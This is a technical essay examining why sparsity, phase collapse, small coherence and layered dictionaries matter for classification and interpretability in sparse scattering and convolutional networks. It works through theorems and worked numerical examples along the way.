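These experiments replace phase collapse with thresholding, so they show that thresholding is a poor substitute. They do not test whether thresholding would add anything to a network that already collapses phases.

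### Why thresholding cannot separate equal means

Suppose a single complex coefficient z responds to the stripes in two classes of texture, with modulus 1 in class A and 2 in class B. The stripes can begin anywhere, so the phase is uniformly distributed in both classes. The values of z lie on two circles around zero, one for each class. Both class means are zero, but the modulus separates the classes perfectly.

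Soft-thresholding with a threshold of 0.5 shrinks the circles to radii of 0.5 and 1.5. With a threshold of 1, class A shrinks to zero and class B lies on a circle of radius 1 around it. The code for class A is then as sparse as possible, but both class means are still zero, and so is the Fisher ratio.

Classes of natural images resemble this example because an object can usually appear a few pixels to the left or right. Guth and colleagues show that wavelet responses therefore have a mean close to zero in every class at scales where such shifts are common. Thresholding keeps the phases of these responses uniform, so it cannot separate the class means. At larger scales, position can be informative because the sky, for example, is usually at the top of a photograph, and this may be why skip connections help.

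The same limitation applies to a sparse code in an arbitrary real dictionary if its weights can have either sign. If α is the code of β, then −α is the code of −β. When β and −β are equally likely within every class, the average code is therefore zero for every class, however the dictionary was trained. A linear classifier trained with the logistic loss then learns nothing from the code.

### Why repeated thresholding stalls

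One thresholding step can still reduce the variation within classes whose means differ. Guth and colleagues give two theorems that explain why further steps, each applying a new dictionary to the previous code, don't continue this reduction if nothing collapses the phases in between.

One theorem gives a lower bound on the entropy, a measure of randomness, of a code's phases, and this bound rises as the sum of the moduli falls. Changing to another orthonormal basis doesn't alter the total entropy of the representation. If the new basis makes the code sparse, with a small sum of moduli, the moduli can contain little of that entropy, so the phases must contain more.

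The other theorem covers the extreme case where the phases are completely random and independent of the moduli. Each coefficient in a new basis is then a weighted sum of terms with random phases. These sums rarely cancel to zero, so the new coefficients are not much sparser than the old ones. Numerical estimates suggest that no orthonormal basis can lower the expected sum of the moduli by more than about 11%. Without a sparser representation, another threshold can separate little noise from the signal.

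Guth and colleagues present this as a qualitative explanation. Real codes need not have completely random phases, and the theorems cover orthonormal bases but not dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. In their analysis, thresholding can become useful again after a phase collapse, because removing the random phases allows another sparsifying step to work.

### What positive codes do

The sparse scattering network does not use the sign-preserving thresholding of these experiments. It requires every weight to be non-negative, so each layer applies the thresholded rectifier. We can split this function into two parts:

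max(u − λ, 0) = ½ sign(u) max(|u| − λ, 0) + ½ max(|u| − λ, 0).

The first part is half of the soft-thresholded value and keeps the sign of u. The second part shrinks u in the same way but discards its sign. Positive codes therefore sparsify and provide sign-independent information in a single operation.

Rectification can separate classes even without a threshold. If a response is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its rectified value has mean σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Two classes with standard deviations of 1 and 2 therefore both have mean zero before rectification and means of about 0.4 and 0.8 afterwards.

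However, non-negative weights can still preserve the sign. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) points out that any code with signed weights can be rewritten as a non-negative code by adding the opposite of each atom to the dictionary. The weight −0.7 on D_1 becomes 0.7 on −D_1. A linear classifier can subtract the two non-negative weights to recover the signed one, or add them to get its absolute value. The non-negative code helps the classifier by making this absolute value available. The sign is lost only if the opposite atom is missing or a later step adds the two weights.

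Guth and colleagues observe that earlier sparse-coding networks that classified well, including those of Zarka and colleagues, all used non-negative codes or additional rectifiers or moduli. They credit the good accuracy to the collapse of signs or phases rather than to sparsity. The evidence for the sparse scattering network is less direct because nobody reports a version with signed weights, so its improvement over the plain scattering transform cannot be attributed to sparsity alone.

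In a language model, the sign of an atom's weight can be meaningful. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that keep the weights of largest magnitude together with their signs. One atom had a positive weight for "man" and a negative one for "woman", a contrast that a non-negative code would have to split between two atoms. They report that, across four language models, their method gave better reconstruction and more interpretable features than two common non-negative methods. Readable atoms therefore don't always require both sparsity and non-negativity.

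### A result in favour of signs

In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems at first to contradict the idea that classifiers benefit from losing signs. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they replaced the magnitude of every neuron's output in every layer with a random number but kept the original signs. Accuracy remained at 93% to 95%. Flipping 20% of the signs instead reduced it to about 10%, which is chance.

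This also worked with tanh, which is smooth and preserves the sign of its input, so at least on small images, a network can classify well with such a non-linearity. The ResNets of Guth and colleagues had no biases in their hidden layers, which may explain why their results differed. With a bias b ≠ 0, tanh(u + b) no longer gives opposite outputs for u and −u, so it can give classes different means even if their responses had the same mean before the non-linearity.

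For a rectifier, the sign in this study records whether the neuron is active. If the finding applied to a non-negative sparse code, it would suggest that the list of active atoms carries more information about the class than their exact weights. But Göring and colleagues studied neurons, not dictionary atoms, and they took the fixed signs from a run of the network with its proper magnitudes, so the magnitudes may have been necessary to produce the signs. Random magnitudes also lowered accuracy by about 36 points, even with the signs held fixed, in an ordinary feedforward network with rectifiers trained on photographs of house numbers.

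### How the results fit together

Sparsity and phase collapse solve different problems, and the sparse scattering network suitably applies phase collapse first. Its scattering transform takes the modulus of the wavelet responses or rectifies them before they reach the dictionary. The second-round coefficients no longer depend on the phase, although the first-round ones still do to some extent. The class means therefore differ before sparse coding begins, so even a linear classifier on the scattering coefficients does far better than chance. A threshold can then remove variation within classes whose means are already separate.

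The argument about repeated thresholding does not rule this out, because the network's twelve layers together compute a single sparse code of β, using β at every step, rather than sparsifying one code after another.

The best evidence that sparsity itself improves classification comes from the deeper networks that threshold between scattering layers. Soft-thresholding, which preserves signs, lowered their ImageNet error by 10.9 points, from 42.3% to 31.4%. The thresholded rectifier, which discards signs, lowered it by only another 1.7 points. Most of the improvement from the added step therefore did not require that step to discard signs, since the wavelet layers around it had already dealt with the phases.

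The relative performance of the nonlinearities changes when no scattering transform comes first. Zarka and colleagues applied a single learned frame directly to pixels, followed by a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, the error was 34.8% with soft-thresholding, 28.1% with absolute values and 26.5% with the thresholded rectifier. Objects can appear anywhere in these images, so the average image of each class is almost a uniform colour and the class means differ little. On MNIST, where the digits are centred and their averages look different, the errors were 1.4%, 1.3% and 1.3% respectively. As the theory predicts, soft-thresholding works about as well as discarding signs when the class means are already separate.

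A network can also reach high accuracy after a scattering layer without thresholding. The phase-collapse network reached 30.1% this way, though it has almost twice as many wavelet layers as the network with thresholds, and it has skip connections. In older experiments, sparsity did not always help. *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* found no improvement from enforcing sparsity in shallow networks on two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101. Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues found that sparsity did improve classification when they artificially added redundancy to the features. The value of a sparse code therefore seems to depend on what the representation contains before coding.

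### Separating the two causes

To measure the two effects in the sparse scattering network itself, one could train four versions with the same scattering input and the same number of atoms:

- a dense code with signs, obtained by penalising the squared weights;
- the absolute values of that dense code;
- a sparse code with signs;
- the absolute values of that sparse code.

The baseline is the dense code with signs, which is a linear function of β. If the absolute values of this code achieve most of the existing network's gain, then discarding signs is the main cause. If the sparse code with signs achieves most of it, then sparsity is the main cause. The gain could also appear only when the code is sparse and its signs are discarded, which would mean that each effect depends on the other.

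For this test, the network has to take absolute values before it averages the code over neighbouring positions, because otherwise positive and negative weights would cancel. The classifier should be linear, because one with hidden layers can compute absolute values itself and hide the difference. A fifth version, with non-negative weights on both the atoms and their opposites, would show whether giving the classifier both signs separately is enough.

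### Fewer active atoms, shorter explanations

Apart from any effect on accuracy, sparsity shortens the sum that a linear classifier computes to score a class, because the sum has one term for each active atom. At a single position of the sparse scattering network, the sum would have about 82 terms instead of 2,048, and a higher threshold would usually reduce that number. A shorter sum makes a decision easier to explain, but only if we know what each atom stands for.

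Making the code sparser can merge features that people would prefer to keep separate. Suppose images vary in ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether an animal has stripes and whether it stands on grass. One dictionary has 20 orthogonal atoms, one for each value of each property. Every image activates ten of them with weight 1, so the sparsity penalty is 10λ. Another dictionary has a unit-length atom for each of the 1,024 combinations. Every image activates only one of these atoms, with weight √10, which lowers the penalty to about 3.2λ.

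The penalty favours the larger dictionary, whose explanations are as short as possible. If stripes determine the class, each of its atoms is also active on only one class, but no atom represents stripes. Someone reading the dictionary would have to compare hundreds of combinations to discover that stripes determine the class.

*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (Roy, Misra and Singh, 2026) tested extreme sparsity by training sparse autoencoders with 8,192 atoms on a network that reconstructs synthetic images. As the number of active atoms was gradually reduced from 500 to 50, the share of dead atoms (those active less than 0.1% of the time) rose from 1.2% to 34.4% on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes, and from 4.8% to 62.7% on Shapes3D, which shows coloured objects in a room. The reconstruction error remained stable, and 100 further rounds of training revived few atoms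 or none.

With a penalty on the sum of the weights instead of a fixed number of active atoms, 41.7% and 90.6% of atoms were dead. The penalty also produced sparser codes, so the comparison does not show which method produces more dead atoms at equal sparsity.

The outcome that Roy and colleagues call a collapse of interpretability does not necessarily make the code harder to read, because an atom that is never active cannot mislead anyone. Reading the code depends on whether the remaining atoms are meaningful. The study counts an atom as specialised if its activity shares more than a set amount of information with one known property of the image, such as an object's colour. On Shapes3D, the number of specialised atoms fell from 905 to 328, but their share of the atoms still in use fell only from about 12% to 11%. Further training then raised the number of specialised atoms by 82%, although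 most of the dead atoms stayed dead.

For dSprites, the paper gives two different counts of specialised atoms at the final sparsity, 1,188 and 328, which are 22% and 6% of the atoms in use. The earlier share was 15%, so it either rose or fell depending on which count is correct. The experiment is good evidence that extreme sparsity can leave much of a dictionary unused, but it does not establish whether the surviving atoms become easier or harder to read. The dictionaries were also trained for reconstruction, and a classification loss might keep different atoms in use.

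## What small coherence contributes: a stable and unique choice of atoms

Sparsity limits how many atoms are active on an input, but not which ones. If several atoms point in almost the same direction, a slight change in the input can shift weight from one to another, which makes it risky to interpret the activity of any particular atom. The coherence μ measures this similarity as the largest overlap between two different atoms in the dictionary.

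### How credit moves between overlapping atoms

Take two unit-length atoms D_1 and D_2 with inner product 0.95, about 18 degrees apart, and let a third atom D_3 be their sum, scaled to length one. D_3 lies halfway between the other two and has an inner product of 0.987 with each. With λ = 0.1 and non-negative weights, four similar inputs have these sparse codes:

| Input | α(1) | α(2) | α(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
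| 0.5D_1 + 0.5D_2 | 0 | 0 | 0.887 |
| 0.6D_1 + 0.5D_2 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.937 |
| 0.8D_1 + 0.2D_2 | 0.550 | 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.2D_1 + 0.8D_2 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.345 |

The first input is an equal mixture of D_1 and D_2, but neither is active. D_3 can produce the same vector with a weight of 0.987, while D_1 and D_2 need a total weight of 1, so using D_3 gives a smaller penalty. The residual is 0.1D_3, and its correlation with D_1 is 0.0987, just short of the 0.1 at which D_1 would become active. Adding δD_1 to the input raises this correlation by only 0.025δ, because a larger weight on D_3 accounts for most of the addition. D_1 therefore becomes active once δ exceeds about 0.0503.

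Other small changes to the input have a much larger effect on the code. The first and third inputs differ by a vector of length 0.095, less than a tenth of the length of either, but D_1 goes from inactive to having the largest weight, and D_3 loses more than half of its weight. The code changes by 0.77, eight times as much as the input, while the approximation Dα changes by only 0.087. The same change in the opposite direction favours D_2 instead of D_1. The dictionary as a whole therefore gives a stable description of the input, and only the division of weight among its atoms is unstable.

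Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, measure how close an inactive atom is to becoming active as λ minus the size of the atom's correlation with the residual. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, call this quantity the encoder gap. If one atom is active and the input is a multiple of it, the gap for any other atom is λ(1 − c), where c is the overlap between the two atoms. The gap is 0.1 for orthogonal atoms, 0.02 for the earlier pair with inner product 0.8, and 0.0013 for D_1 here. The residual never changes by more than the input does, so a change in the input smaller than the gap cannot activate the atom.

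Sulam and colleagues study dictionaries trained on a classification loss and prove that a small perturbation of the input cannot change the predicted label if the gap is large enough. The required gap depends on the size of the perturbation, the classifier's margin and the overlap between atoms. Raising λ widens the gap but can make the classifier less accurate.

The code can also change when the dictionary changes, for example during further training. Mehta and Gray prove that an input keeps the same active atoms if the dictionary changes by less than a limit proportional to the gap. In the example, this limit is roughly 0.00006 for the first input, compared with 0.005 if the atoms were orthogonal. Mehta and Gray needed such a result to bound how well a classifier based on sparse codes performs on new data. Earlier bounds for dictionaries trained to reconstruct relied only on the stability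 of the reconstruction error, which is much easier to prove.

Training on labels may encourage atoms to overlap. Mehta and Gray suggest that dictionaries trained this way work well because they pack more atoms into the regions where prediction is difficult, though they do not test this intuition. If it is right, atoms would be easiest to confuse with one another where the classes are hardest to tell apart.

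### When the sparse code contains the right atoms

The third input in the table equals 0.8D_1 + 0.2D_2, but also 0.6D_1 + 0.395D_3. Both codes use two atoms and reproduce the input exactly, so counting atoms does not reveal which is right. Small coherence rules out such ties. If s atoms are enough to produce an input and

sμ < 1/2,

then no other code with s or fewer atoms produces it.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose s atoms are active with weight 1 each. An active atom's correlation with the input is at least 1 − (s − 1)μ, because each of the other s − 1 active atoms can subtract at most μ. An inactive atom's correlation is at most sμ. So when sμ is below 1/2, every active atom correlates more strongly with the input than any inactive atom.

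The condition also helps with the problem that the network solves, which penalises the sum of the weights instead of their number. Zarka and colleagues, citing a result by Donoho and Elad, write that the two problems then select the same atoms. The selections can still differ, because the penalty removes atoms with small weights. For example, when λ = 0.1, the input 0.05D_1 has the code zero, however small the coherence is. With a suitable threshold, the condition can guarantee in general that the code contains no wrong atoms, but the code contains all the right ones only if their weights are large enough.

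### Why the algorithm converges

Zarka and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their network, whose thresholds fall from layer to layer. Let α⁰ be the sparsest code that approximates β within a given error, and let w = β − Dα⁰ be the residual. The thresholds are λ_n = λ_0 γ^(−n), where λ_0 is at least as large as every correlation between β and an atom, and γ lies between 1 and 1/(2sμ). Such a γ exists only if sμ < 1/2. Every threshold must be at least the largest correlation between w and any atom, divided by 1 − 2γsμ.

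The proof is by induction. It shows that after every layer n

- all the active atoms also belong to α⁰;
- every weight is within 2λ_n of its value in α⁰.

Both hold at the start. The initial code is zero, so it has no wrong atoms, and the choice of λ_0 ensures that no weight in α⁰ exceeds 2λ_0.

Now suppose both hold after layer n, and consider an atom that does not belong to α⁰. Before thresholding, its value in the next layer is the sum of two terms. The first is interference from the at most s atoms whose weights are still wrong. Each weight is off by at most 2λ_n and each overlap is at most μ, so the interference is at most 2sμλ_n = 2γsμλ_(n+1). The second is the atom's correlation with w, which is at most (1 − 2γsμ)λ_(n+1) because of the lower limit on the thresholds. The sum is at most λ_(n+1), so thresholding sets it to zero and the atom stays inactive.

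For an atom in α⁰, the same two sources shift the weight by at most λ_(n+1), and thresholding shifts it by at most another λ_(n+1). The new weight is therefore within 2λ_(n+1) of the correct one, which completes the induction.

The error bound thus shrinks by a factor of γ at every layer. If four atoms are active and μ is 0.0625, then sμ is 0.25 and γ can be almost 2, so each layer nearly halves the bound. But the proof assumes the worst case at every step, where all the weights are wrong by the maximum amount, all the overlaps are as large as μ, and all the interference adds up in the same direction.

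### The condition fails in the trained network

In Zarka and colleagues' trained network, sμ is about 60, which is 120 times the limit. They do not say whether s is the average or the largest number of active atoms. If it is the average, about 82, then μ is about 0.73, so the two most similar atoms are only about 43 degrees apart. If s is the largest number, μ is lower.

For comparison, 2,048 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a coherence of about 0.3. Zarka and colleagues let each atom cover a single position of the grid so shifted copies of an atom could not overlap, and they expected this to keep the coherence small. A coherence of 0.73 would mean that training still produced at least one pair of atoms far more alike than the random directions would be.

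No choice of atoms could have met the condition. The matrix DᵀD holds the inner products of all pairs of atoms. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to 2,048, and at most 256 of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all 256 are equal to 8, which gives 16,384. This is also the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal accounts for 2,048, which leaves at least 14,336 for the overlaps between different atoms. There are 2,048 × 2,047 such entries, so their average square is at least 0.0034, and the largest overlap is at least the square root of that:

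μ ≥ √((2,048 − 256) / (256 × 2,047)) ≈ 0.058.

This is the Welch bound, which *Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) uses in its sum-of-squares form. Even a dictionary that reached this bound could satisfy sμ < 1/2 only with eight or fewer active atoms. With 82 active atoms, sμ would be at least 4.8.

More refined coherence arguments would not close the gap. *Recovery of Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (2011) explains that coherence-based guarantees covering every possible input hold only up to about √d active atoms in d dimensions. This limit, known as the square-root bottleneck, is about 16 atoms for 256 dimensions.

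### What successful convergence establishes

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Two atoms with an inner product of 0.8 violate it even when only one atom is active, yet the input D_1 had the code (0.9, 0), which selects only the correct atom. Zarka and colleagues make the same point about their network and support it with measurements. In addition to the errors given above, 0.02 for their network and 0.45 for the fixed-threshold algorithm, they report 0.23 for FISTA, a faster variant of the fixed-threshold algorithm.

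But the theorem bounds the distance to α⁰, the sparsest code, while the experiment measured the distance to the code that minimises the sparse coding objective. A small error in the experiment shows that the network solves its optimisation problem well, but does not show that the solution contains the right atoms. In the overlap example, all four codes in the table are exact solutions, yet they are very sensitive to the input.

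It is unclear what the right atoms for photographs would be, because photographs are not made by adding up scattering atoms and so have no true code to recover. Candès and Plan (2008), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, note that in image processing "there is no ground truth associated with each coefficient". They judge a code by how well it approximates the signal, which assesses the dictionary as a whole.

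Convergence failed when the overlaps were larger. In the version of the network with separate detector directions, the corresponding product is about 300, and the output does not minimise the sparse coding objective. If 82 atoms were active there too, the largest inner product between a detector and another unit's atom would be about 3.7, compared with size 1 between each detector and its own atom, so some detectors would respond more strongly to another unit's atom than to their own.

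### Average-case guarantees

The condition sμ < 1/2 is based on a worst case that is rare. If the signs of the active weights are random, the interference from s atoms mostly cancels and grows like μ√s instead of sμ. In a dictionary that reached the Welch bound, the typical interference from 82 atoms of weight 1 would be about 0.5, compared with 4.8 in the worst case. *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation* (2009) accordingly obtains a limit on s proportional to 1/μ² for several signals that share the same active atoms. The value of 1/μ² is 292 at the Welch bound but only about 2 at a coherence of 0.73.

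Candès and Plan prove an average-case theorem for single inputs with noise. They assume that every set of s atoms is equally likely to be active and that every active weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. Sparse coding then selects exactly the right atoms with high probability if three conditions hold:

- the coherence is at most a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of atoms;
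- s is at most another constant times M/(‖D‖² log M), where M is the number of atoms and ‖D‖ is the largest singular value of the dictionary;
- every non-zero weight is more than 8√(2 log M) times the standard deviation of the noise.

For 2,048 atoms in 256 dimensions, the second condition limits the number of active atoms to about 34 times the constant, and the third requires weights 31 times as large as the noise. Candès and Plan don't specify either constant, so we cannot tell whether a network with 82 active atoms could qualify. *Why Gabor Frames?* (2010) gives a constant for a simpler method that thresholds the correlations once. It requires μ ≤ 0.1/√(2 log M), or about 0.026 here. This is below the Welch bound, so no dictionary of this size qualifies.

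The assumption about signs is a more basic obstacle. All the weights in the sparse scattering network are non-negative, so interference can cancel only if the overlaps between atoms have different signs, and nobody has reported how those overlaps are distributed. The active sets are not random either, since atoms for fur and whiskers, if the dictionary has any, would tend to be active together.

An average-case guarantee also allows exceptions, and these can be ordinary-looking signals. Candès and Plan give an example with signals of length 256 and a dictionary of 256 spikes, each non-zero at a single position, and 255 sinusoids. The coherence is only 0.088. A constant signal of height 1 can be written as a sum of 24 atoms, but the absolute values of their weights add up to about 430. It can also be written as 256 spikes of weight 1, for a total of 256. Sparse coding penalizes total absolute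 weight, so it activates all 256 spikes instead of the 24 atoms.

Coherence must be limited even when the signs of the weights are random. With the atoms D_1 and D_2 from the overlap example, the input 2D_1 − 2D_2 has correlations of only 0.1 and −0.1 with the two atoms. At λ = 0.1 its code is zero, although both weights are 20 times the threshold in magnitude.

### One code for each input

"Unique" can refer to the code of an input in a given dictionary, to the dictionary that fits a set of data, or to the dictionary that best predicts a set of labels. The first kind of uniqueness requires very few assumptions. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows that if the entries of a dictionary come from a continuous probability distribution, then with probability one every input has exactly one sparse code. This holds for any number of atoms, even if they overlap heavily.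 The proof is for signed weights, but the same argument works for non-negative ones.

In special cases, an input can have more than one optimal code. For example, if a dictionary contains the same atom twice, the two copies can share the weight in any proportion. Tibshirani gives an example with ten atoms in five dimensions, in which two algorithms found different optimal codes, one with four active atoms and the other with three. All the optimal codes of an input still have the same approximation Dα and the same total weight, even though the contributions of individual atoms can differ.

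A unique code can still be unstable or contain the wrong atoms. Each input in the overlap example has only one optimal code, and so does the constant signal that activates 256 spikes. So even if an atom is active in the only optimal code, this is weak evidence that the input contains what the atom represents.

### One dictionary for the data

Suppose data vectors are sums of atoms from a hidden dictionary. The dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine its atoms uniquely, apart from their order and scale. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the dictionary is identifiable under three assumptions. Every data vector must be a noiseless sum of at most k atoms. Different codes with at most k active atoms must give different vectors, which means that every set of 2k atoms must be linearly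 independent. There must also be enough data. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with at most k active atoms per vector then has the same atoms as the original, apart from their order and scale.

When k = 1, every data vector is a multiple of one atom. If each atom appears at least once, the data contain every atom's direction, so any other dictionary that represents them with one active atom per vector must contain the same directions. For larger k, the data lie in many k-dimensional subspaces, each spanned by k atoms, and the proof recovers the atoms from how these subspaces intersect.

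One version of the theorem ensures enough data by using k + 1 random examples of every possible set of k atoms. That is 135 examples for ten atoms and k = 2, and about 10^150 for 2,048 atoms and k = 82. These numbers are sufficient, though far fewer examples may be enough. But the assumption of exact sums clearly fails for the sparse scattering network, whose approximations differ from β by about half the length of β.

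Gribonval and colleagues study the usual objective, the squared error plus the penalty on the weights, and allow for noise and outliers in the data. They prove that with high probability this objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary, though training may still end at a different minimum.

Their main condition requires the cumulative coherence, the largest total overlap between one atom and any k others, to be at most 1/4. A dictionary with a coherence of 0.73 fails this with a single active atom, and one that reached the Welch bound would fail with five. Their model also requires the signs of different active weights to be uncorrelated, which excludes codes that are always non-negative. The number of examples must grow in proportion to dM³, where d is the dimension and M the number of atoms. For the scattering network's dictionary this is about 2 × 10^12, up to a constant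 factor, while the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs contain about 2 × 10^8 positions.

Gribonval and colleagues also explain why such results are useful. Finding the true dictionary is important for interpreting the atoms. For compression or noise removal, it doesn't matter which of two equally good dictionaries is found. The results can still help there, because training usually minimises a convenient substitute for the performance that people want. Knowing where the substitute's minima lie can help to show that dictionaries at those minima perform nearly as well as the ideal one.

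Both theorems concern dictionaries that reconstruct their data. The sparse scattering network learned its dictionary from a classification loss, so neither theorem would apply even if that dictionary's coherence were small.

### One dictionary for the labels

Labels alone tend to determine less. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, consider a vector of features f(x) from which a linear predictor W computes the scores Wf(x). Suppose a network learns Lf(x) instead, where L is an invertible matrix that mixes the features. The predictor WL⁻¹ then gives the same scores, so the labels can determine the space that the features span but not the axes within it.

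Requiring a sparse code restricts this freedom, because mixing the code's entries usually destroys its sparsity. Some freedom remains, as in the earlier example, where two dictionaries were equally accurate but only one had atoms tied to classes.

Lachapelle and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by requiring the predictors to be sparse. They assume many prediction tasks, each depending on only a few features. Suppose there are two features, and some tasks depend only on f_1 and others only on f_2. If a network learns g_1 = f_1 + f_2 and g_2 = f_1 − f_2 instead, a predictor can still recover f_1 as half the sum of g_1 and g_2, but it needs two features instead of one. Requiring every predictor to use as few features as the true one therefore excludes the mixed version.

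Their theorem states that the best representation under this rule recovers the true features up to order and scale. It assumes infinitely many tasks and, in addition, that

- the distribution of labels determines the scores;
- the features vary enough to span all their dimensions;
- the tasks vary enough, both overall and among those that use the same features;
- for every feature, the tasks that do not use it together use all the others.

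The last assumption fails if two features always occur together. For example, if each task uses features {1, 2}, {3} or {1, 2, 3}, every task that doesn't use feature 1 also doesn't use feature 2. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that such features would remain mixed with each other but separate from the rest. The theorem does not require the features to be statistically independent.

They tested the idea on computer-generated images of coloured objects in a room, with artificial tasks that each depended on a few known properties of the scene. With a suitable penalty on the predictors, the learned features matched the true properties well, even when the properties were strongly correlated. A rival method that assumes the properties are independent did much worse in that case. But they could not choose the penalty's strength by checking predictions on new data, because a representation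 with mixed features can predict just as well.

The sparse scattering network does not meet these conditions. It has sparse codes, but its classifier can use all 2,048 atoms for every class. Treating each of the 1,000 classes as a separate task would not be enough either, because the theorem requires the predictors' weights to vary continuously. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with a finite set. One could still borrow the idea and train the network with a linear classifier and a penalty on the number of atoms each class uses. The theorem would not cover that network, but the penalty would favor atoms that are useful on their own.

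### Unique atoms need not be readable

None of these theorems implies that a person can interpret an atom. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which small patches of natural images were compressed to half their size with a random matrix before the atoms were learned. The atoms looked like noise instead of the usual oriented edges. Yet the codes were essentially the same as those of the uncompressed patches, and correlating each coefficient with the original patches recovered the edges.

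The same procedure, averaging image patches with each weighted by the atom's coefficient, might help with the atoms of the scattering network, which can't be displayed as images. But the scattering transform discards much of the position and phase information, so patches that activate the same atom could have their light and dark stripes in different places, and the average might be a grey blur.

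Lachapelle and colleagues assume from the start that the features are meaningful to people. Under the assumptions of their theorem, learning recovers a set of true features, and they write that the exact form of these features depends partly on what the practitioner considers interpretable. If the tasks happen to depend on a few features that no person would recognise, learning recovers those instead. Experiments are needed to test whether people find the atoms of less coherent dictionaries easier to read, and whether repeated training runs produce the same ones.

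## Atoms as building blocks in networks with many layers

An atom is easiest to read when it adds something visible to the data, as an edge does to an image patch. In a network with several dictionaries, only the atoms of the first do this directly. Each atom of the second dictionary represents a combination of atoms from the first. A deep atom can be called a building block only if the code of each layer at least approximately reproduces the code below it, and if the atom combines few enough atoms from the layer below for a person to understand the combination.

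### Atoms made of atoms

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, Papyan, Romano and Elad describe an image β with a chain of sparse codes. With two layers, the chain is

β = D⁽¹⁾α⁽¹⁾, α⁽¹⁾ = D⁽²⁾α⁽²⁾,

where D⁽¹⁾ and D⁽²⁾ are whole dictionaries, each containing copies of a few small patterns at many positions. The code α⁽¹⁾ describes the image and is also the data for the second dictionary. Substituting one equation into the other gives β = D⁽¹⁾D⁽²⁾α⁽²⁾, so the columns of the product D⁽¹⁾D⁽²⁾ show what the deep atoms look like in the image. Papyan and colleagues call these columns "molecules".

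Suppose the images show digits on a seven-segment calculator display, and the first dictionary has one atom per segment. One deep atom has a weight of 0.71 on each of the two right-hand segments and zero on the other five, so its molecule is a vertical bar. Another has a weight of 0.58 on each of the three horizontal segments and zero on the rest. The digit 3 is the sum of 1.41 times the first molecule and 1.73 times the second.

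Suppose instead that a deep atom has the weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.4, 0.3, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.3 on the seven segments. It also has length one, and we can still draw its molecule, but the segments are unevenly bright and three of them are negative. It would be hard to say what such an atom stands for. A combination of such atoms will usually have non-zero weights on nearly all the segments too, so α⁽¹⁾ is no longer sparse.

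Papyan and colleagues generalize this into a bound on the number of active atoms in each layer. For example, if two atoms are active in the third layer and every atom uses at most five atoms of the layer below, then at most 10 atoms are active in the second layer and 50 in the first. Codes can therefore become sparser with depth, and at the extreme a single deep atom would describe a whole image.

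A sparse recipe can still mislead if the atoms it combines overlap. Suppose a deep atom has a weight of 0.71 on each of two atoms that are almost opposite, with an inner product of −0.95. They nearly cancel, so the molecule's length is only 0.22. Two orthogonal deep atoms can also have very similar molecules if each uses a different one of two overlapping atoms in the layer below. Small coherence in D⁽²⁾ therefore doesn't guarantee that its atoms look different in the image.

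### What a forward pass recovers

Papyan and colleagues estimate the codes one layer at a time. They compare the image with every atom of the first dictionary, subtract a threshold b⁽¹⁾ and set negative results to zero. Then they do the same with the result and the second dictionary:

α̂⁽¹⁾ = max(D⁽¹⁾ᵀβ − b⁽¹⁾, 0), α̂⁽²⁾ = max(D⁽²⁾ᵀα̂⁽¹⁾ − b⁽²⁾, 0).

This is the forward pass of an ordinary convolutional network with rectifiers, if we read its filters as atoms and its biases as negative thresholds. Papyan, Romano and Elad conclude that the chain of sparse codes is the model of images that such networks implicitly use. The formula alone can't establish this, because a network with random filters performs the same operations. To find out whether α̂⁽¹⁾ is close to D⁽²⁾α̂⁽²⁾ in a trained network, one has to measure its activations.

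Each layer compares its input with the atoms only once, so it cannot correct for overlap between them. In the earlier example of two atoms with inner product 0.8, a single comparison gave (0.9, 0.7) instead of the sparse code (0.9, 0). Suppose the second dictionary contains the atoms A = (1, 0), which uses only the first of these atoms, and B = (0.71, 0.71), which uses both. The sparse code's inner product is 0.9 with A and 0.64 with B, so A is the correct match. For the output of the single comparison, the values are 0.9 and 1.13, so the second layer responds more strongly to B.

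There are conditions under which this can't happen. If the number of active atoms in every neighbourhood of every layer is below ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the coherence of that layer's dictionary, then an image has only one such chain of codes. For the forward pass to find the right atoms, the conditions are stricter and also depend on the error that a layer inherits from the one below. Its error bound in layer i is

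ε_i = √s (ε_(i−1) + (s − 1)μa + b_i),

where s is the number of active atoms in a neighbourhood, a is the largest weight and b_i is the threshold.

The error bound grows quickly in an example with four active atoms of weight 1 in every layer, a coherence of 0.01 and no noise. The first threshold must be at least 0.04 to keep wrong atoms inactive in the worst case, which gives an error bound of 0.14. In the second layer, the threshold rises to 0.18 and the bound to 0.70. That bound is so large that the theorem's condition fails in the third layer, although the same condition would have allowed 50 active atoms in the first.

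Without noise, solving the full sparse coding problem in each layer removes this difficulty and recovers the chain of codes exactly. With noise, the error bound is multiplied by 7.5√s per layer, where s is the number of active atoms. For four active atoms that is a factor of 15, so after three layers the bound is 3,375 times the noise. These upper bounds assume worst-case noise, and Papyan and colleagues expect an analysis of random noise to give slower growth.

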